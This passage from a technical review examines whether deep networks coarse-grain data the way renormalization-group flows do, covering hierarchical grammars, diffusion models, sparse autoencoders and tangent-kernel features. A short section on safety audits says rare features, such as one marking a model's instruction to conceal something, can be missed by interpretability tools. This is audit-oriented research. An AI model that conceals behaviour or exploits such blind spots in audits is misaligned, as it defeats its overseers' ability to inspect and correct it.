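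The amount of data the networks needed closely followed n m^L. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that no group was correlated with the class, deep networks failed even when trained on 90% of the inputs. Depth also did not help networks trained in a regime where their features hardly change, which limits what the kernel theories in the previous section can explain about hierarchical data.

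*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a stand-in for the rules at the corresponding level of the hierarchy from inputs and labels alone. These stand-ins are enough to learn the task, although the exact rules are generally impossible to recover.

Cagnetta and colleagues roughly checked the formula against real images using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With L = 3 and m between 5 and 15, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose values of L and m that seemed reasonable, and nobody has measured the number of synonyms in a photograph.

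### Predicting the next symbol

A language model can't simply discard which synonym it has read, because nearby details may determine the next token. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, work out what a model needs to predict the last symbol of a sequence. In the eight-symbol example, it needs the seventh symbol itself, the parent of the fifth and sixth, and the single symbol that stands for the first four. This is the best summary, and it keeps more detail about recent symbols than about earlier ones. It has at most 8³ = 512 possible values, compared with up to about 2 million for seven separate symbols.

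The classifiers learned all levels at about the same training-set size, but models trained to predict the next symbol learn them in stages as the training set grows. If the common ancestor of two symbols is one level higher, their correlation is typically weaker by a factor of m. With m = 4, detecting it directly takes about 16 times as much data. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, conclude that a training set of a given size reveals correlations only up to a certain range, and so only the lower part of the tree. They conjecture that real text also has such a range. This would explain how the benefit of more data depends on a model's context length, and their measurements on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles agreed with the prediction.

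### A phase transition in diffusion models

Researchers can use diffusion models to look for a hierarchy in data whose rules nobody knows. These models learn to generate images or text by removing noise in small steps. Greenspan and colleagues consider them one of the clearest cases of RG-like behaviour in AI, with the noise level as the scale, although diffusion acts on individual samples rather than on the couplings of a system in equilibrium.

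Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, asked what survives if one adds a limited amount of noise to an input and then removes it. For the random hierarchy model, they calculated how much of the tree an ideal denoiser can recover. Let p be the average probability that it assigns to the correct symbol at one level. At the next level up, the probability is approximately

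p′ = [p^s + g(1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)].

Here p^s is the probability that the whole group is correct. The fraction of groups that are grammatical is f = m/v^(s−1), so f(1 − p^s) is the weight of wrong groups that the grammar allows. A few of these are synonyms of the correct group, so they still give the right parent and contribute the term with g = f(m − 1)/(mv − 1).

For a grammar with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is 0.25 and the map has three fixed points. Two are stable: p = 1, which is certainty, and p = 1/32, which is chance. Between them is an unstable one at p = 0.293. Starting on either side of it leads to opposite results:

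| Levels up | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| More noise | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With enough levels, a small increase in noise changes the class from almost certainly recoverable to unrecoverable. This transition occurs only if sf is below 1, because few enough groups of symbols are then grammatical that an error in one symbol can be detected from the correct symbols next to it.

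This is closer to an RG flow than most of what researchers have found in networks. The same map applies at every level, and near the unstable fixed point it multiplies a small deviation by 1.44 per level, much as blocking magnifies a small deviation from the critical temperature. But the quantity that flows is the denoiser's certainty about symbols. The fixed point is a property of the task of recovering a noisy input, so it would exist even if no network had learned the grammar.

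Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet photographs by adding noise, removing it with a trained diffusion model, and comparing an image classifier's representations of the original and the result. The similarity of the classifier's final outputs dropped sharply at about half the maximum diffusion time, while the similarity in its early layers declined smoothly. After the drop, the two images were more similar in the early layers than in the final outputs. Some new images reused parts of the old ones, such as a sofa whose armrests were shaped like a car's headlights. A theory in which noise simply removes fine detail first would not predict this.

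The same theory predicts that symbols with a common ancestor change together, in blocks that are largest at the transition. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) looked for these blocks in text. They hid some of the tokens in Wikipedia passages, had a diffusion language model fill them in and recorded which tokens had changed. The changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven or eight tokens, when about 60% were hidden. In images, the correlation distance showed a similar peak at 60–70% of the maximum diffusion time.

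The same calculation for a Gaussian random field with a power-law spectrum gave a correlation length of changes that kept growing until the noise was at its maximum, with no peak in between. The experiment can therefore detect structure that a power-law spectrum alone doesn't produce. However, the theory predicts that the length diverges in a deep enough tree, and the eight tokens found for text are only about the length of a clause. The result for text supports some grouping of words but not a hierarchy that extends over paragraphs.

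### Merging characters into tokens

Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a language model's vocabulary of tokens, resembles blocking. It starts from single characters and repeatedly replaces every occurrence of the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. In "low lower lowest", two merges make "low" a single token.

Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, treat the number of merges as a scale and ask how the statistics of a text change with it. In a collection of film reviews, token frequencies approached Zipf's law as merging continued. Under this law, the second most common token is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Berman and Stapleton describe continued merging as the linguistic equivalent of a flow to large scales and Zipf's law as its universality class.

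Berman and Stapleton also derived the entropy per token of a text whose tokens are independent and follow Zipf's law. They compared it with the average entropy of predictions from small GPT-2 models trained on text after different numbers of merges. After 100 merges the formula gave about three times the measured value, but after many more the two nearly agreed. Attention between nearby tokens also weakened with more merges, which they take as a sign that longer tokens depend less on their neighbours.

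The link to RG remains an analogy. A merge shortens the sequence but loses no information, since one can always split the new symbol back into its parts. The vocabulary grows at every step, so the description doesn't keep the same form. Berman and Stapleton also calculate no couplings or critical exponents.

Zipf's law is also the wrong kind of evidence for a critical point. Lin and Tegmark point out that it concerns only how often each word occurs, and that a sequence can obey it without any long-range correlation. Shuffling all the tokens in a corpus leaves every frequency unchanged but destroys the mutual information between positions. The entropies may also agree because each merge makes the average token in a fixed collection of reviews rarer, so a model has fewer examples of each token and may rely on overall frequencies instead.

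### Attention, negation and irregular grammar

A convolutional network whose windows match the tree has to combine symbols level by level, whereas a transformer doesn't have to, because attention can connect any two tokens in any layer. The transformer can still learn the hierarchy. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that it improves more slowly with data than a convolutional network, whose shared local weights give it access to stronger correlations.

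Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, dropped another simplifying assumption of the original model, the fixed tree. In their grammar a symbol can expand into two or three others, so the boundaries between blocks aren't fixed in advance. The sequence abc might be one group of three, or the pair ab followed by the start of another group. Similarly, a reader of "The complex houses soldiers and their families" may first take "the complex houses" for a noun phrase. Correlations at other scales can resolve such ambiguities, and the amount of data needed still grows only as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. For both convolutional networks and transformers, the data needed grew as predicted.

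Negation is a problem for any coarse-graining that averages. Adding "not" to "The film was good" reverses the verdict but would barely change a majority vote over the words. The random hierarchy model can represent this sensitivity to small changes. In the eight-symbol grammar, only three of the 31 alternatives to each grammatical pair are synonyms, so replacing one pair with another usually changes the parent and can change the class.

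The scope of a "not" is harder to capture. "She did not resign because of the scandal" can mean that she stayed, or that she resigned for another reason. The importance of a "not" depends on the sentence it appears in, whereas the relevance of a perturbation in RG doesn't depend on where on the lattice it occurs.

Real grammar is also less regular than these models. The parse trees that Nakaishi and colleagues studied violate context-free independence, which all versions of the random hierarchy model assume. They caution that a network's ability to learn context-free grammars does not explain how it learns English syntax, though these grammars might describe more abstract structure. English also has fixed patterns with their own rules, such as "day to day". *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) reports that probes on BERT, an early transformer, recognize this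 pattern best in the late-middle layers. So a pattern of three adjacent words can be clearest far from the input, although a strict match between layers and block sizes would place it near the input.

### Linguistic levels from layer to layer

In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick argued that BERT's layers follow the traditional order of language processing, with parts of speech and syntax before meaning. If so, the layers would correspond roughly to the levels of a tree. Recent studies of larger models only partly support this order.

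*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) assigns tokens a polarity from the geometry of their vectors alone, without training a probe. (The name is unrelated to the Ising model.) In early layers, the correlation between polarity and a token's syntactic type reached 0.8. The polarities changed in the middle layers, and the late layers showed hints of semantic organization. The pattern appeared in BERT, GPT-2 and the newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also used geometric methods and describes its results as partial confirmation of the order from syntax to meaning, with the two only partly separable.

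In the larger body of probing work, syntax appears later. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, compared 56 studies that reported where in a model probes detected syntactic information best, and the middle layers were the most common location. The studies may not conflict, since a token's syntactic type is simpler than the structure of a whole sentence. If so, "syntax first" applies only to the token's syntactic type, which is clearest near the input.

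A peak for syntax in the middle layers doesn't mean that later layers have discarded it, as an RG step would, because each layer still contains essentially the whole prompt. He and Su's law for next-token prediction can't establish the order of linguistic properties across layers, since it doesn't distinguish between those properties.

The synonym test would be more direct. Cagnetta and colleagues suggested applying it to language models when they introduced the random hierarchy model. One could replace single words, then phrases, then whole sentences with others of the same meaning, and find the first layer where each replacement no longer affects the vectors. If layers coarse-grain text level by level, the vectors should become insensitive to word choice first and to the wording of whole sentences last. The final layers would probably break this pattern, because predicting the next token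 requires selecting particular words again.

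## Using relevance to find features inside a network

Someone who wants to know why a language model gave a certain answer faces thousands of numbers per token in every layer. An RG account would help if it reduced them to a short list of features, ordered by relevance at a chosen scale, with a bound on how much the omitted features could change the model's behaviour. The bound would be new, because existing tools already list features but, as Greenspan and colleagues point out, can't guarantee anything about what they leave out.

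### The scale-aware agenda

Greenspan and colleagues call their programme scale-aware interpretability. They distinguish implicit renormalization, the coarse-graining a network does by itself during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalization, which an analyst's tool does afterwards, for example by clustering neurons or keeping only the largest eigenvalues of a kernel. Each has its own cutoff. A finite network trained on finite data resolves detail only down to some level, while a tool's settings determine how much detail it reports. If the tool's cutoff is finer than the network's, the tool reports some distinctions that the network never learned.

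In their scheme, the analyst supplies a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, at least one observable (a measurable behaviour, such as accuracy on a task) and a tolerance for error. The scheme should return a smaller set of features, a ranking and a bound. Under the bound, changing only the discarded features could alter the observable by at most a set amount ε. They call this property separation of scales. For example, the observable might be a score y = 3a + 0.01b, where b lies between −1 and 1. Dropping b changes the score by at most 0.01, so an analyst with a tolerance of 0.05 can ignore it.

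They expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" with physics, and do not claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. If discarding small-scale components damages performance, they offer several possible explanations. The scheme may order features along the wrong scale or set its cutoff at the wrong level. Its notion of relevance may not match the detail the computation needs. Or it may have dropped a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. These explanations can help repair a scheme, but they also make the general idea hard to refute, because any failed experiment can be blamed on the particular scheme instead.

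The agenda proposes a toy model of renormalization in networks and a general-purpose tool, but leaves developing both to future work. For now, the candidates are existing tools.

### Features that split

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time rarely works. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

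f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The entries of f, called latents, outnumber the entries of x, but only a few are active for any one token. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible under that restriction. If a latent is active mainly on commas, researchers take "comma" to be the feature it represents.

A larger dictionary usually gives more specific latents. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a latent for scientists that splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They compare this splitting to an RG flow in which quantities that look identical at coarse resolution separate at a finer one.

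Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that latents do not always split cleanly as an SAE grows. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent had taken over that name. They call this absorption, and it means that anyone using the general latent to find female words would miss "Lily". It results from limiting the number of active latents. If the model represents "Lily" by adding a direction for female words to a direction for the name, two latents could reconstruct the vector, but a single latent pointing along the sum can also reconstruct it and leaves room for another active latent.

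In RG, a definite map produces the coarse variables from the fine ones, but no such map connects two separately trained SAEs of different sizes. Bussmann and colleagues also cite a finding by Patrick Leask and colleagues that when the dictionary size doubles, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

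Their remedy is a nested design, named after Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the main part of the training loss is

L = Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. The early latents must reconstruct x without help from later ones, so they can't leave "Lily" to a latent further down the list. Bussmann and colleagues trained this version on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and four shorter prefixes, the shortest with 2,048. With an average of 40 active latents per token, it compared with a standard SAE as follows:

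| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate for first-letter features | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The first-letter rows concern features such as "begins with E". A high absorption rate means the general latent often does not activate on words it should cover.

They also deleted the latents for one concept and checked which classifiers became less accurate. The loss of accuracy was better confined to the intended concept than with other SAEs. But researchers had trained these classifiers to detect the concepts, so the result shows that the latents separate the concepts cleanly but doesn't show whether Gemma uses them.

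A Matryoshka SAE gives nested descriptions, and deleting the later latents turns a fine description into a coarse one. Dictionary size therefore acts as a cutoff that sets the resolution. The method has no renormalization-group flow, because the researchers chose the five sizes and nothing in the method describes how the latents at one level interact or rescales them for comparison with the next level.

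*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extracts features by matching pursuit, which selects the dictionary direction that best explains the vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. The features it selects first tend to be coarser. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the agreement between this method and Matryoshka SAEs makes it more likely that the network's own representations are ordered from coarse to fine. I think the agreement is weak evidence, because both methods favour large reductions in squared error and so would put common, strong features before rare, weak ones in almost any data.

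A feature's rank may also depend on the training run. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training does not guarantee that the same valuable features recur across runs or sparsity levels. If a feature's rank changes with the SAE's random starting weights, it partly reflects the SAE rather than the network being studied.

### Features from the tangent kernel

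SAEs use only a layer's activations. Jennifer Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, instead looks at how the output depends on the weights. For a network with output f and weights W_μ, the empirical neural tangent kernel is

K(x,x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ).

The neural tangent kernel is large for a pair of inputs when a small training step on one would also change the network's output for the other. Each of the kernel's eigenvectors assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so the eigenvectors can serve as candidate features, ranked by their eigenvalues.

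A tiny network shows why this ranking can reflect the task. Let f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where the a's and b's are weights. Then

K(x,x′) = (a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂′.

If training has set a₁ and b₁ to 2 and a₂ and b₂ to 0.1, the two coefficients are 8 and 0.02. When x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the kernel ranks x₁ 400 times higher than x₂, whereas PCA of the inputs can't distinguish them.

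Lin first tested the idea on networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 29, where the features are known to be waves. In a network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. Each of the 14 frequencies has a sine and a cosine, which makes 28 waves per family, so each block of 56 has room for two families. The first block matched the waves in a and in b, and the second matched those in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for the waves in a and the second scored 26.5 for those in a + b, while random directions scored about 1.8.

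The first block's score is less impressive than it looks because the block was already present before training. With this input encoding, the first layer contributes to the kernel only when two inputs share a value of a or b, and this structure alone produces waves. The second block came to match the waves in a + b during training, and the match improved fastest near the onset of grokking.

A one-layer transformer trained on the same task used only two frequencies, 1 and 12. The leading eigenvectors of its kernel matched the waves at those frequencies with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for random directions. Networks with other starting weights use other frequencies, so the kernel recovered which frequencies this network uses, which the data alone don't determine.

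The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, and 1,024 passages from simple stories. For 14 grammatical features, such as "noun" and "past tense", Lin compared the best of the kernel's top 25 eigenvectors in each layer with the best of the top 25 principal components of the activations. The measure was the chance that a passage with the feature scores higher than one without it. The kernel's eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 features, with an average of 0.89 against 0.85. But the labels described the next word the model predicted, which favours a kernel built from the output's gradients. A fairer comparison would include features of earlier words.

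In principle, one can discard eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a cutoff, use the remaining kernel to approximate the network's function, then raise the cutoff and repeat. Greenspan and colleagues describe this as RG within a single model. Lin compared eigenvectors with known features but did not carry out this sequence of cuts. The kernel-mode theory of Coppola and colleagues has a flow, but it relies on a power-law spectrum, which has no natural place to cut. The modular-addition network's spectrum has sharp drops, which provide natural cutoffs but also rule out scale invariance.

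### Attempts to coarse-grain the kernel

A spectrum can also be steep in a practical application. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) applies the kernel to a dataset of superconductors and finds fewer than ten features with eigenvalues between 10⁶ and 10⁹. A two-dimensional map of the distances between materials captures 92% of the variance, and a third dimension raises this only to 95.3%. These results show strong compression at one resolution, but they don't involve repeated coarse-graining.

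A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes a repeatable step. It treats the kernel as a set of couplings between inputs, or between weights, and converts it into a random walk that is more likely to move between strongly coupled items. Groups of items that the walk rarely leaves become the coarse variables.

For example, take two pairs of items. From any item, the walk goes to each member of its own pair (including the item itself) with probability 0.49 and to each member of the other pair with probability 0.01. The eigenvalues of this walk are 1, 0.96, 0 and 0. Two are close to 1 and a wide gap follows, so there are two groups. The coarse walk stays in its current group with probability 0.98 and has eigenvalues 1 and 0.96, so it keeps the slow process and drops the fast ones. Because the result is also a random walk, one can apply the procedure again.

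The gap would therefore determine the number of groups, and the absence of a gap would suggest that the scales do not separate. The post reports no experiments, and it describes the method as only "inspired by RG" if there is no fixed point. Kernel entries can also be negative, so they can't be used directly as probabilities. One option in the post is to use absolute values, but then two inputs that push the output in opposite directions count as similar.

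The post also suggests that weights may form clear groups only for particular kinds of input. A weight could belong to one group when an image classifier processes a 3 and to another when it processes an 8, and averaging over all images would blur both groups. Clustering the inputs first and then grouping the weights separately for each cluster would test this. Chen and colleagues' merging of hidden units comes closest to testing repeated coarse-graining inside a trained network, but it did not use this kernel.

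### Small does not mean irrelevant

Most of these tools rank features by size, measured by variance, eigenvalue or contribution to reconstruction error. But Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found in *Small Singular Values Matter* that the smallest components of a weight matrix can be important. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. In a large random matrix they fall within a predictable range, which runs from half to one and a half times a typical value if the matrix is four times as long as it is wide. A singular value outside this range suggests that training has put it there.

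In the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama, some matrices had singular values beyond both ends of the range, and the corresponding directions overlapped strongly with the main directions of variation in the layer's activations. Staats and colleagues then removed a tenth of Pythia's singular values at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the feedforward layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths.

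Their second experiment fine-tuned BERT, meaning trained it further, on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterward caused a sharp drop. They warn that pruning a model after alignment training could undo the alignment, although they tested question answering, not alignment.

One explanation is that a singular value measures how much a matrix scales its input along a direction but doesn't reflect how much the input varies along it. A direction with a smaller singular value can therefore have a larger effect on the output. For example, a singular value of 0.2 turns an input standard deviation of 10 into an output standard deviation of 2, while a singular value of 1.5 turns an input standard deviation of 0.5 into only 0.75.

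The result counts against ranking features by size, but RG classifies perturbations by whether they grow under the flow. A magnetic field is relevant because it grows, however weak it is at first. The equivalent for a network would be to rank features by how much later layers amplify a change in each one. Variance and eigenvalue cutoffs are convenient substitutes, but these experiments show that they can fail. The fine-tuning result also shows that a bound established for one version of a model may not hold after further training.

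### Rare features and average errors

A safety audit may need to detect behaviour that almost never occurs, but an SAE's training loss gives little weight to features that rare. If a feature appears on one token in a million and contributes 100 to the squared length of the vector, leaving it out adds 0.0001 to the average error. Leaving out a feature that appears on one token in a hundred and contributes only 0.1 adds ten times as much. The nested SAE would favour the second feature, even if the first marks an instruction to conceal something.

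One response is to choose the harmful behaviour as the observable, since relevance in this agenda depends on the behaviour of interest. A feature that is unimportant for average prediction could then rank first. But the auditor must know which behaviour to measure and have inputs that trigger it.

The type of bound matters here too. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable, but would ideally like a strict one. If the squared effect of the discarded features averages one millionth, the effect can exceed 1 on at most one input in a million, which still allows up to a thousand such cases over a billion queries.

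A strict bound on how much a discarded component can change the output is easy to write down but usually too loose to be useful. If each of 30 layers can at most double the difference between two vectors, discarding a component of size 0.001 can change the output by at most about a million. Physicists get much tighter bounds when interactions are local and the effects of small-scale fluctuations die out with distance. Networks would need a comparable property, and nobody has yet identified one that holds across a large language model.

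### Dangerously irrelevant variables

Physics has its own examples of variables that shrink under the flow and still can't be set to zero. Near its critical temperature, a magnet in more than four dimensions has a free energy of roughly

tm² + um⁴,

where m is the magnetization and t is negative below the critical temperature. The coupling u is irrelevant. In five dimensions, each step with b = 2 halves it. But the magnetization that minimizes the free energy is m = √(−t/2u), which grows as u shrinks. With t = −1, it is 1 for u = 0.5 and 10 for u = 0.005. With u = 0 there is no minimum at all, so the theory without u gives no sensible answer. This is what physicists mean by dangerously irrelevant.

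Greenspan and colleagues emphasize that such a variable can be irrelevant near one fixed point and relevant near another. One example is a three-dimensional magnet whose spins are arrows that turn in a plane, with a slight preference for six directions. At the critical temperature, this preference shrinks under the flow and doesn't affect the critical exponents. Below that temperature, the flow leads to a different fixed point, where the preference grows and determines which way the aligned arrows point.

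A network can have a similar weakness wherever it normalizes its vectors. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, (a, b), and divides them by the length of the vector. If a is usually 5 or −5 and b is 0.01 or −0.01, then b usually becomes about 0.002 or −0.002 after normalization. On a rare input with a = 0, the normalized vector is (0, 1) or (0, −1), so what the later layers receive depends only on the sign of b. Neither test would show that b can matter this much, because its variance is tiny and removing it has almost no effect on typical inputs.

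Fine-tuning could expose such features by moving a model into a regime where they matter. The results from BERT would fit this but don't establish it, because fine-tuning also changes the weights and may have added the information in the small singular values.

### Predicting features, then removing them

A feature can match a label perfectly without affecting the output, since usable information isn't always used. Lin acknowledges that the tangent-kernel results are correlational, and the Fruit of Preterition post also calls for ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. If a network stores a feature in two places, removing either copy alone may change nothing, so one must also remove both together. Setting a component to zero may produce a vector the network never normally encounters, so replacing it with its value from another input is usually safer.

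The tools discussed so far find features after training and interpret the ranking afterwards. A decisive test of the RG account would make its predictions first:

1. Use the data alone to predict which features each layer should keep, in what order the others should fade, and how large their remaining effect on the output can be.
2. Train networks of several depths from different starting weights. Include controls with random weights and shuffled labels.
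3. In each layer, replace the features that should have faded with their values from other inputs, one at a time and together. Do the same with the features that should survive.
4. Search the discarded directions for the change that affects the output most, including on rare inputs, and compare that effect with the predicted bound.
5. Repeat the comparison with the same number of features from PCA, an SAE and the tangent kernel.

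Synthetic data with a known hierarchy are the natural starting point, as Greenspan and colleagues also recommend. Cagnetta and colleagues did part of the test in their synonym experiment on the random hierarchy model, but they changed only the inputs and did not replace features inside a layer or look for the worst case.

Even finding every feature on the list would not favor RG over other explanations, because the list follows from the grammar alone. An RG theory should also predict the relative rates at which features fade, regardless of the network's depth.

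For text, RSMI could supply the prediction, since one can train its encoder without using the language model. If the RG account is right, removing the resulting features from the model's middle layers should damage its predictions about distant text much more than removing equally large features chosen by variance. However, an analysis of the data can predict only what networks with different starting weights have in common. It could not have predicted, for example, that the two-frequency transformer would learn frequencies 1 and 12.

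No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have combined a prediction from data with interventions in each layer of a language model.
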